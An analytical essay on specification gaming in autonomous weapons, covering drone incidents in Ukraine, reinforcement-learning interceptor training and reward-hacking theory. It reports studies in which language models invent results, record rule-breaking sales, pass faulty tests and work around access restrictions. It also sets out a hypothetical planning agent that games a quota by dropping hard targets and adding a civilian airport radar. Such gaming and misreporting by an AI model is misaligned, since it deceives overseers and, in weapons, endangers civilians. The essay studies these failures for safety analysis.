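In June 2026 New Scientist reported a Ukrainian test in which drones selected and killed people on their own. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters, set to "Terminator mode", to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024. The drones had no connection to an operator and sent back no video.

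People learned the result by flying piloted drones over the area afterwards, and Kokhanovskyy described it as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This leaves most of the ten drones unaccounted for. They may have struck the same targets, missed or found nothing. Without video, nobody could check what each drone had detected before it attacked.

Kokhanovskyy is the only named source for the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and is unlikely to, because Ukraine officially has no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. Tom's Hardware describes Ukraine's rules as a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage. Small Wars Journal describes the ban more broadly, as covering any use of AI in the final stage of interception, which is hard to reconcile with the routine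 use of lock-on.

The public accounts establish nothing about the software except that onboard AI searched for targets. They do not describe the categories it recognised, its training images, or the rule that turned a detection into an attack. A trained detector followed by a fixed rule is the most likely design, but this is an inference from how other drones work.

The test would be poor evidence of gaming even if every detail were confirmed. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Almost any attack would satisfy an instruction that broad, and the reported deaths of two soldiers were what the people who launched the drones wanted.

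### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which also summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to choose its final target itself using a system trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

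The evidence for autonomy comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who examined wreckage. According to Meduza, the drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The Molniya drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are common in robotics. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs and said it does not sell the computers in Russia.

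The investigators said they had read unencrypted data from one of these modules. It contained images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which categories of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. This is much more detail than anyone has given about the ten quadcopters. It supports the view that the drone combined a learned detector with a programmed route.

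Meduza reports that the module came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider refers to modules from other Russian drones. The wreckage that New York Times reporters photographed came from two other drones. The reports don't describe the detector's training images or error rate, or establish whether it recognised a propane tank before the crash. The missing antennas and radio silence make remote control unlikely, but they don't show what the software was doing in the last seconds.

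Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. An earlier claim appears in the OECD's database of AI incidents, where *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes attacks by another Russian drone on groups of people, including at markets. The entry's summary is AI-generated and has no comparable forensic detail, so Bondar's description may still be right.

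According to the published account, the three deaths happened because the drone hit a building on its way to an intended target, not because of misrecognition. A drone with hand-written guidance could have crashed into the same building, and the crash did nothing to advance this drone's objective.

In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) discusses both incidents and argues that learning systems adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. For this, the article cites an OpenAI experiment in which agents learned to play hide-and-seek by reinforcement learning. Neither the quadcopters nor the Molniya is known to have learned anything in flight, so the argument does not apply to them as described.

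Specification gaming could arise from the way armed forces improve such drones. Suppose a developer sends out several versions of a detector, counts the strikes each one reports, and keeps the version with the most. A version that mistakes many other objects for targets would report the most strikes, and without a video link the developer could not check what the drones had hit. The developer would then be selecting for false alarms, even though each drone still followed a fixed rule.

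## Weapon components trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike a classifier, a reinforcement learning agent can change what it observes next and how much reward it can still earn. A weapon trained this way could learn to manipulate its surroundings, its sensors or its opponent if training rewarded this.

### How a drone learns to intercept

In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a policy to fly a small propeller-driven drone into other drones. They wanted a cheap defence against long-range attack drones such as the Shahed. The training took place in a simulator, where crashes cost nothing, and each simulated second contained about 50 rounds of the same loop:

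1. The simulator holds the *state*, which includes the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. The policy receives only part of it, such as an estimate of where the target is and the time since the camera last detected it.
2. The policy, a neural network, chooses an *action*: a setting for the throttle, the ailerons, the elevator and the rudder.
3. The simulator calculates how both aircraft move.
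4. A formula turns the result into a *reward*.

The learning algorithm regularly adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. Each attempt ended when the drone came within three metres of the target, lost sight of it for four seconds, stalled or flew too low. The researchers started with slow, nearby targets and made the task harder each time the policy intercepted 75 percent of them.

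With 50 steps a second and the software's default discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten seconds away is discounted to less than 1 percent of its value. Van Hamersveld and colleagues used 0.999, which leaves 61 percent.

Rewarding only interceptions would teach the policy very little at first, because a drone that moves at random may never hit anything. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes this problem in a simulated dogfighting contest. The simulator rewarded an agent only for pointing almost exactly at a nearby opponent, so the team added rewards for intermediate steps. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives an agent 1,000 points for a victory and deducts 1,000 for a defeat, but also rewards it along the way for pointing its nose at an enemy. Each added reward is a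 proxy that the policy might learn to exploit.

### Which proxies are safe to maximise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic and the bedroom, no change in which rooms it cleans can raise its score and leave the owner worse off, so the proxy is unhackable. If it earns points only for the attic, it scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would be better off with those two clean, so the proxy is hackable.

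Even the proxy with two rooms fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen, never cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It earns 0.9 points on average, and the owner gets an average of 1.9 clean rooms. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every time, its score rises to 1 but the owner gets just one clean room.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Over all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards is constant, so that every policy earns the same.

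A coin toss shows why. Suppose both rewards are rescaled so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. (If the best and worst policies are not the same under both rewards, the proxy is already hackable.) Suppose also that the rescaled rewards differ on some policy, which scores, say, 0.4 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true reward. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the original policy to this agent raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. This argument needs an agent that remembers the toss, but the paper proves separately that the result also holds for agents without memory.

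The result is different when the policies are restricted to a finite set. As long as they don't all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. A weapon that had to choose from a fixed, finite set of behaviours could therefore have a simplified reward that was still safe.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition counts any pair of policies, including pairs that training would never find, and Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. But unless a weapon's reward ranks policies exactly as its commanders would, nobody can establish that the weapon is safe by checking the reward formula without also knowing what the weapon can do.

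### An air defence agent that looks away

In a hypothetical example, an agent aims a radar and fires interceptors at missiles approaching a town. A destroyed missile disappears from the radar, so the engineers give the agent one point for each missile that disappears from the radar before reaching the town. Each shot destroys its target 70 percent of the time.

| Behaviour | Average points per missile | Average share of missiles stopped |
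|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turn the radar away | 1 | 0 |

Early in training the agent acts at random, so it sometimes turns the radar away as a missile approaches. Turning away earns 0.3 points more than an average shot, so training makes it more likely. By the end of training, the agent never fires and gets a perfect score.

The engineers could penalise the agent for turning the radar. A penalty of 0.5 would reduce the reward for turning to 0.5, making shooting the better choice. But if the simulator included jamming that cut the chance of a hit to 0.4, turning would again be the better choice. The penalty would also discourage useful turns, such as one towards a second group of missiles.

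Taking control of the radar away from the agent is more reliable. The agent can then only shoot or hold fire, and its points match the number of missiles it stops, so it cannot earn more points while protecting the town less. This removes the exploit without changing the reward, so a weapon's set of possible actions matters as much as its reward.

However, removing an action closes only the exploits that use it. If the engineers had left out the condition about reaching the town, the agent could have earned a full point by holding fire, because a missile that hits the town also leaves the radar picture. The agent could have gamed its reward this way without controlling the radar.

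Some weapons can't give up control of their sensors. The interceptor drone's camera is fixed in its nose, so the camera moves whenever the drone turns. Van Hamersveld and colleagues used the true distance in the simulator, not the drone's own estimate, to calculate the reward for closing in, so the drone gains nothing by looking away. Engineers training the air defence agent could likewise have the simulator count destroyed missiles directly.

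Another option is to limit what the learned policy controls. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, the learned policy makes tactical decisions while a separate controller keeps the aircraft stable. This should prevent some exploits of the simulated flight physics, but the policy could still find tactics that raise its score without achieving the intended goal.

### Agents that gamed simulated combat

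Some of the clearest first-hand cases come from StarCraft II, a science-fiction war game. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers rewarded teams of agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Some enemy units have shields that recover over time. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage the shields again. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 100 of shields, killing it immediately earns 200 points, while stripping its shields ten times earns 1,000.

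In another experiment with the same game, the researchers left out such intermediate rewards, but the agents exploited the simulator instead. They learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently for them. Their rewards rose, so training seemed to be going well. A military agent might similarly learn to trigger a backup mode whenever an engagement became difficult, and its developers would notice only if they watched its behaviour as well as its score.

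Designers of air combat agents often try to close loopholes in advance. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets its penalties so that an aircraft that destroys two opponents and then hits the area's boundary still gets a negative total. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) gives its final reward only when a missile hits the opponent, and nothing for ramming. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent loses 5 points for crashing or being shot down and 0.1 for every shot it fires. These terms suggest what the designers wanted to prevent, but they don't show that any agent did it.

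Other loopholes may remain. In the ground combat simulation used for *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), a side that enters a city keeps collecting points for it after leaving, until the enemy moves in. An agent could therefore earn points by passing through one city after another without holding any of them, which would be specification gaming if its commander wanted the cities defended.

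Rewards for a good position carry a similar risk, because an agent can collect them for as long as the fight lasts. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a method for training teams of aircraft, includes the term

(1 − θ/π) · e<sup>−*d*/*D*</sup>,

where θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction of flight and its nearest enemy, *d* is the distance to that enemy, and *D* is the maximum engagement range. An aircraft close behind an enemy earns nearly one unit of this reward at every step. Suppose that each unit is worth one point, a win is worth 1,000 and a fight can last 2,000 steps. Following the enemy without shooting would then earn almost twice as much as winning immediately.

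Van Hamersveld and colleagues designed their reward to prevent this kind of loitering. An interception at step *t* adds a bonus of *c*(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the time limit, so the drone loses *c* points for every step it delays. This works as long as the drone can't gain more than *c* points per step by waiting.

Their reward for closing in makes that condition harder to check. It is capped so that the drone gains little from approaching faster than a chosen safe speed, but the cap also limits the penalty for falling back quickly. Three steps of closing in at the safe speed earn 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.3, while falling back the same distance in one step loses only tanh(3), or about 1.0. A potential-based reward would cancel out when the drone returned to its starting distance, but this one leaves a net gain of about 1.3. The drone would struggle to exploit this, since it must also keep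 the target in view, but the bonus has to outweigh that gain as well.

There are no good figures for how often military agents game their rewards. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The frequency of hacking varied with how often the agent received rewards and how well these matched the true objective. The best countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled scenarios. These results are weak evidence about weapons, which have different simulators and rewards.

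### What a penalty achieved in a small test

A penalty works best when engineers know every exploit it must cover. Osei (2026) tested this in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells containing four pieces of dirt and a bin. The proxy score is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a sensor, and the true score is the number of pieces the robot delivers to the bin. The robot can also cover dirt with a rug, which raises the proxy score in a single action.

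Osei trained one agent on the sensor's count for 500 episodes. In its final run, the agent covered two pieces and delivered none, yet the count reached 23 out of a possible 24. Because the count starts at 20, the agent must also have picked up a third piece, although the paper reports a gain of only 2.

A second agent trained for 800 episodes with a 2-point penalty for covering dirt or still carrying any at the end, so covering a piece now earned 1 − 2 = −1. This agent also reached 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two pieces. According to the paper, it abandoned no dirt either, but the reported penalty count shows that it picked up one piece and never delivered it.

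In this grid, every gain on the sensor is either a delivery or an event that the penalty covers:

proxy gain = deliveries + penalised events.

If the software allows at most *K* penalised events, the robot must therefore deliver at least its proxy gain minus *K*. This guarantee depends on a complete list of exploits. Osei had one because the grid was built around the exploits, but the designers of the StarCraft agents did not know beforehand that their agents would leave the battlefield.

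Recorded demonstrations of cleaning without the exploit, which made up half of each training batch, also helped the penalty work. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true score fell back towards that of the agent with no penalty. The results come from a single layout and one final run per agent, so they show that a penalty can remove a known exploit, but not how reliably it does so.

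### What a frozen policy keeps

Once engineers freeze a policy, the search for new exploits ends. The policy no longer uses the reward formula, so deleting the formula from the weapon would change nothing. But if the air defence agent had learned to turn its radar away, it would still do so in battle, even though it would earn no points there. If the maker later retrained it on the same reward, the next software update could contain new exploits.

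Some exploits work only in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play the video game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing and made fireballs vanish as they formed, a weakness the real game does not have. A policy for evading missiles could fail in the same way if it learned manoeuvres that confused only the simulated missile. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) lists several earlier projects that used reinforcement learning for evasion, including one that validated its policy in another simulator. Testing in a second simulator could expose a flaw in the first, unless both share it.

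A frozen policy can also fail without specification gaming, because the real world differs from its simulator. An early version of the interceptor drone's policy received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In real flight the controller ran continuously, so this number grew far beyond anything in training and the drone behaved unpredictably. In other early tests, the policy received data 10 to 20 times a second, although it had been trained with data arriving 40 to 50 times a second.

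After the flight tests, van Hamersveld and colleagues found an error in the simulator's physics that had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. The policy had worked anyway, perhaps because training had varied the aircraft's properties by up to 30 percent. It did worse against targets flying at 20 metres a second, faster than most of those it had trained on. In the corrected simulator, it intercepted 70 percent of them, while a simple written rule that steers the nose towards the target intercepted 92 percent. The learned policy usually did better than this rule when the target manoeuvred.

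In the real flights, the drone passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within three metres of a moving one in four of eight. Against a real drone, the researchers counted three interceptions in six attempts. Pilots took over each time to prevent a collision, and the distances, estimated from video, were about three, six and eight metres, so the count depends partly on judgement.

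In one of the failures, the drone chased a bird or another aircraft that the human operators had also mistaken for the target. The simulator included gaps in detection but no false detections, so the policy learned to keep flying towards the last estimated position when the camera lost sight of the target. This is useful when the target is real, but here it made the mistake worse. It wasn't specification gaming, because the behaviour had served its purpose in training.

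The drone also swung its rudder from side to side throughout each flight, though apparently less as it neared the target. The researchers tested whether the swinging improved its distance estimates, helped it find a lost target or acted as a brake, and found no support for any of these explanations. Conventional software could take over the rudder with little effect on the interception rate. The researchers suspected that the swinging increased some part of the reward but could not confirm it. Earlier policies, trained with weaker penalties for flying at a steep angle to the airflow, had swung the elevator instead, so the reward probably influenced the behavior. It is unknown whether this was reward hacking, but retraining the policy with one reward term removed at a time would be a way to find out.

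### When the opponent can still learn

In the AlphaDogfight contest in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the pilot was free to learn during the contest but the agents were not. In the fifth fight, the pilot went down to the minimum permitted altitude. Heron's agents had dropped below that limit in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, but the company had worked on the weakness before the final, and the tactic failed. If the weakness had remained, the agent could not have corrected it between fights, and the pilot could have exploited it every time.

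Both aircraft routinely broke training limits on how close they could fly to each other and from what angles they could shoot. Human pilots observe these limits for safety, and the pilot said that the AI would exploit their caution. The limits would not apply in real combat, so breaking them was consistent with the goal of winning, but the same behaviour could kill someone in an exercise with real aircraft.

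According to Verdict, DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, warned that the winning agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artefact" of the simulation. That possibility makes the 5–0 result weaker evidence about real dogfights than about simulated ones. According to the encyclopaedia article *DARPA AlphaDogfight*, a successor programme tested its software on a real aircraft, the X-62A, in 2024.

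### Which weapons use reinforcement learning?

The best public evidence concerns flight control. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight trials win* reports the company's claim that it won the trials because it used reinforcement learning throughout, including to control the aircraft. That claim is about contest software, and it doesn't establish that any weapon in service works the same way. Shield AI later bought Heron, and Chakour includes Shield AI's Hivemind software in a survey of systems that apply AI to weapons. Neither fact shows which parts of Hivemind, if any, were trained by reinforcement learning.

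The interceptor drone is a prototype built from off-the-shelf parts, and its design calls for an explosive charge. Reinforcement learning was used only to train the steering policy. A separate trained detector found the target in the camera image, and a person aimed the drone and switched the policy on. Because the policy neither chose targets nor decided when to fire, it had fewer ways to game its reward than an agent that could.

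Reinforcement learning has trained agents to use weapons in research simulators. The policy in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* controls a cannon as well as the aircraft, and the aircraft in *DRG-MAPPO* learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy without a specific reward for doing so. These simulations don't show that weapons on the market use reinforcement learning. When a maker advertises an "AI" swarm, jammer or targeting system, the software could just as well be written rules, a solver or a trained classifier. Buyers would have to ask how the maker produced each function. Because of secrecy, the lack of a public description is also poor evidence that a weapon does not use reinforcement learning.

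In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) warned militaries that reinforcement-learning agents were prone to reward hacking, behaved badly in unfamiliar conditions and were unsuited to complex real-world use. The paper advised keeping machine learning out of target selection and fire control in the near future. The interceptor's flights have made the judgement about real-world use partly out of date, at least for steering. The advice about targets has held up better, because a faulty reward for steering will mostly produce a drone that misses, whereas an agent that selects targets and earns points for hits could learn to prefer whatever is easiest to hit.

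## Foundation models that plan for or direct weapons

Once engineers freeze a steering policy, it can only repeat the behaviour that training favoured. A frozen language model, however, receives its objective later, as a written instruction, and can search for ways to satisfy it that the user never intended, without further training. Each new instruction is a new specification and may have gaps that earlier ones did not.

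A language model can therefore meet all three parts of the test for gaming while it is in use. The score is whatever counts as success under the instruction, such as reaching a quota or passing a check. The model selects by comparing options in its written reasoning, or by trying one and revising it after feedback. If it works as an agent, using software tools over many steps, the available behaviours include almost anything those tools allow. An air defence solver can only assign interceptors to threats or hold interceptors back, but an agent might also rewrite the list of threats.

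### Tests on office work and coding

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want:

- *Customer service.* The model must give every customer a link for rating its work. It games the task by leaving out the link more often with rude customers than with friendly ones.
- *Data entry.* One of the articles it has to summarise is missing, and it invents a summary.
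- *Email assistant.* It tells its user to ignore a message recommending a better email assistant, more often than a similar message about a different product.
- *Sales.* It reaches a quota by recording sales that break the rules.
- *Programming* (an easy and a hard version). One of the tests for its code expects a wrong answer, and it submits code that passes anyway.
- *Multiple choice* (two versions). It picks an answer that it knows will score well, although the answer is false or the action it describes is harmful.

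The sales setting most resembles a military order with a measurable target. On the last day of the quarter, the model is $45,000 short of its quota, and its emails contain one valid sale, worth about $30,000. It could close the gap by recording a sale at a 21 percent discount, despite its instructions to avoid discounts above 10 percent. It could also record a sale that the customer's chief executive has not yet approved. After each entry, the software displays the total and, if it is still too low, a message that the model can do better.

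The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, most of them released in 2025. Every model gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and two of Anthropic's Claude models least often. Average rates across models were highest in the easy programming tasks, the sales task and the questions that revealed which wrong answer would score well.

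Reinforcement learning for reasoning made gaming more common in all four openly available models that the researchers compared before and after training. The increases ranged from 32 to 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13 and 27 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because developers train these models heavily on coding. If so, a developer who trained a model on automatically scored simulations of military planning might see a similar increase there.

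Giving models more time to reason had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Some gaming therefore seems to come from training and need no deliberate search for a loophole. In other cases the search is visible, as when one Claude model found that an article was missing, read the program that would check its work, saw that it checked only the format, and wrote a summary of the right length.

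Two changes to the instructions helped, though both were less effective in programming. When the researchers told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7 percent. A direct ban on the exploit almost eliminated gaming in the sales task. Bans of this kind, like the penalty in Osei's cleaning experiment, named the exact exploit, so commanders could use them only against exploits they had already thought of.

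### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automatic process that scores a language model's answers. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, the model's answers don't show whether it is trying to do what the developers want or what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell which in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

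Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

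An early version of o3 broke the promise 40 percent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24 percent of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so training had made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader.

This applies the counterfactual test for gaming to a language model by changing the score and checking whether the behaviour changes. The result is strong evidence about these versions of o3 on these tasks. Højmark and colleagues say that it holds only for the kinds of task they tested, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The paper also cites the evaluation organisation METR, which detected cheating at a higher rate in a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, than in any other public model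 it had tested in the same way.

### Working around restrictions on real systems

Similar behaviour has occurred outside artificial tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites. In some cases, it worked around restrictions on the data or web pages it could reach. In others, it exploited a basic software flaw or submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

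*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, adds that in most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and went around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks some of these failures might not have happened if the instructions had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access. It also expects ambiguous tasks to remain common in everyday use.

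A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed more serious incidents, in which Claude took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The company stressed that the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and sometimes tried to end the task. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for a model that plans strikes, since its ordinary use involves instructions to attack.

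### What such tests can show about weapons

These results show that a model can game its specification without military training or a hostile user. A quota, an imperfect check and a task that is hard to complete properly are enough, and military orders often combine all three.

The rates themselves don't apply to weapons. The sales figures come from repeated runs of one scenario, in which the model was told to treat the quota as its "top priority" but only to "avoid" large discounts. A human employee might also have thought the discounted sale was acceptable. Rules of engagement are usually much firmer, and firmer wording nearly eliminated gaming in this scenario.

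But the tests could also understate the risk. They did not include tasks that take many hours, and a model planning a campaign would have more steps in which to find a loophole. Some models' output during the tests mentioned that they might be under evaluation, which may have improved their behaviour. A military version of a model could game its orders more or less often than the public version. Estimating how often a planning model games its orders would require testing that model on realistic orders, with the measures of success that its users apply.

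### How a gamed plan reaches a weapon with fixed rules

A language model does not have to run on a weapon to affect what the weapon attacks. Before launching Harpy, people must decide where it will search, for how long and for what category of target. Suppose that they delegate this work to a planning agent:

1. A commander writes an order and says how staff will measure success.
2. The agent turns the order into a list of targets, search areas and launch times.
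3. A person approves the plan, or other software passes it on.
4. The munition receives its settings and follows its rules exactly.

Any gaming happens in step 2. The damage happens in step 4, and the munition's log would show nothing wrong.

In a hypothetical example, helicopters have to cross a valley at dawn, and a commander orders the agent to suppress the enemy's air defence radars first. The staff want a measure of success, so the order requires the munitions to destroy 80 percent of the radars on the target list. The agent draws up the list and programs ten munitions similar to Harpy.

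The enemy has ten radars. Six are fixed, and a munition has a 0.9 chance of destroying one. The other four are mobile and transmit only briefly, so the chance is 0.5. If the agent sends one munition after each radar, the expected number destroyed is

6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 7.4,

or 74 percent. The agent should report that it does not expect to reach 80 percent.

Instead, it marks the four mobile radars as unconfirmed and removes them from the list. It assigns six munitions to the fixed radars, and the expected number destroyed is 5.4 of the six, or 90 percent, which exceeds the target. But the helicopters will face four working mobile radars, whereas the original plan would have left an average of two.

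If the staff notice, they might replace the percentage with a number, and require at least eight destroyed radars. Shortening the list no longer helps the agent, but adding easy targets does. It replaces two of the mobile radars with a civilian airport's radar and a weather radar, and allows the munitions in those areas to attack any radar that scans the sky. The expected number is now

8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 8.2.

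The munition sent to the airport arrives at the right time, detects a signal of the permitted kind and dives.

The agent gamed its order, which it could do because it controlled the target list. A solver that received the ten radars as fixed inputs could have divided the munitions badly, but it could not have dropped a radar from the count or added an airport. The munition has no score to game, so its failure is the same sort as a missile hitting a radar on a hospital roof.

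Limits on the munition would help with only one of these plans. If its signal library contained only military radars, the munition would ignore the airport. The plan that left out the mobile radars would still go ahead, because every munition in it attacks a legitimate target.

That plan would also be hard to recognise as gaming. A careful analyst might leave out a radar that nobody had detected recently, and a human planner under pressure to report 80 percent might leave it out just to reach that figure. The staff could check by giving the agent the same order and intelligence with a different measure of success. If the mobile radars return to the list, the agent probably dropped them because of the original measure. The staff could also tell the agent that "this target cannot be met" is an acceptable answer.

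### Where the decision to kill is made

CSIS argues that software could meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon if it combines sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike. It says people overlook such software because they picture a drone or a missile. On this view, the lethal decision is made in the software that commands the munitions, and Directive 3000.09 should cover that software.

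The argument is based on the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions. A single attack by a small drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine's Delta software already shares intelligence and helps keep drones out of each other's way. CSIS expects such software to take over more of the work, and says it will "soon" select and engage targets without a human operator.

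If CSIS is right, inspecting a munition's code can't show whether the weapon is exposed to specification gaming, because a rule-based munition might be carrying out a plan that an optimiser chose. This is a serious problem for the sceptics' argument, which concerns what the weapon itself contains.

However, CSIS's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. "Soon" is a forecast, and in the strike missions the paper describes, a commander still decides whether to attack. Software also does not need a language model to give commands. Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers, and ordinary rules or a solver could handle many of the tasks CSIS has in mind. The paper identifies where an optimiser might be used, but does not establish that one is.

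In his interview with Schneider, before CSIS published its paper, Horowitz gave two reasons to doubt that language models will run autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon generally has no data link after launch, so a model that runs only in distant data centres can't control it. Horowitz also found it hard to imagine a language model passing the Pentagon's review even if it could run on board, because it is difficult to know how to test such models for safety-critical uses.

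The cloud argument is sound for a munition that has lost contact. It doesn't rule out the gamed plan for the helicopters, because the agent finishes its work before the munitions take off. Horowitz accepts this limit and says a cloud model could plan or direct military operations.

Horowitz goes too far in saying that a weapon without continuous human oversight has no cloud access "by definition". The Pentagon's definition refers to an operator's intervention, not to data links. A drone connected to a model in a data centre would still select and engage targets without an operator if no person approved them. Jamming makes that design unattractive in Ukraine, but the design could work against an enemy with few jammers. Horowitz also ties his view to current technology, and it would need revising if capable models became small enough to fit on a munition.

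His argument about testing is stronger, but it applies only to systems that undergo a demanding review. CSIS complains that the software layer where the decision is made could escape that review.

Horowitz worries more about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. Soldiers who operate weapons have training and standard procedures to guard against it, but senior leaders who rely on an AI dashboard may not. Gaming would make this bias more dangerous because a gamed plan scores well on the chosen measure, and a busy commander who checks only that measure will approve it.

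### Advice, tasking and direct control

A language model can contribute to an attack in three ways. It can advise, by summarising intelligence or recommending targets to a person who then decides. It can task munitions, by setting their targets, areas and times. Or it can control a weapon directly, by steering it or ordering it to fire during the attack.

In the best-known reports of military use, foundation models advise people. ARI, citing The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, says that American forces used Claude in the 2026 war with Iran and in the raid on Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. In the Iran war, they reportedly used it inside Maven, where people still decide what to strike. ARI reports that AI sped up target selection, that targeting errors occurred, and that it was unclear whether analysts could properly check the recommendations.

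None of this shows that Claude gamed an instruction. A campaign that uses a language model can still strike the wrong building because of old intelligence or a human mistake. To identify gaming, investigators would need the instructions the model received, the measure of success and the alternatives it rejected.

Advice can turn into tasking without any change to the software. If an officer approves every recommendation within seconds, as one Maven user described doing, the model in practice determines what the munitions attack. According to CSIS, the deputy secretary of defense made Maven's software a permanent programme in March 2026, and it is now effectively the backbone of the Pentagon's effort to connect its forces. CSIS adds that the software was built for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or coordinating thousands of drones. Adding those functions would move it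 towards tasking.

The evidence is weakest for foundation models directly controlling weapons. Horowitz said in March that the Pentagon was not using language models to power autonomous weapons and, as far as he knew, had not asked Anthropic to help it do so. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone that can take a goal and do everything else itself, from navigating to choosing how to strike, although Russia's V2U has come closest. CSIS later writes in the same paper that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so it must be using "fully autonomous" in a less demanding sense if both statements are true.

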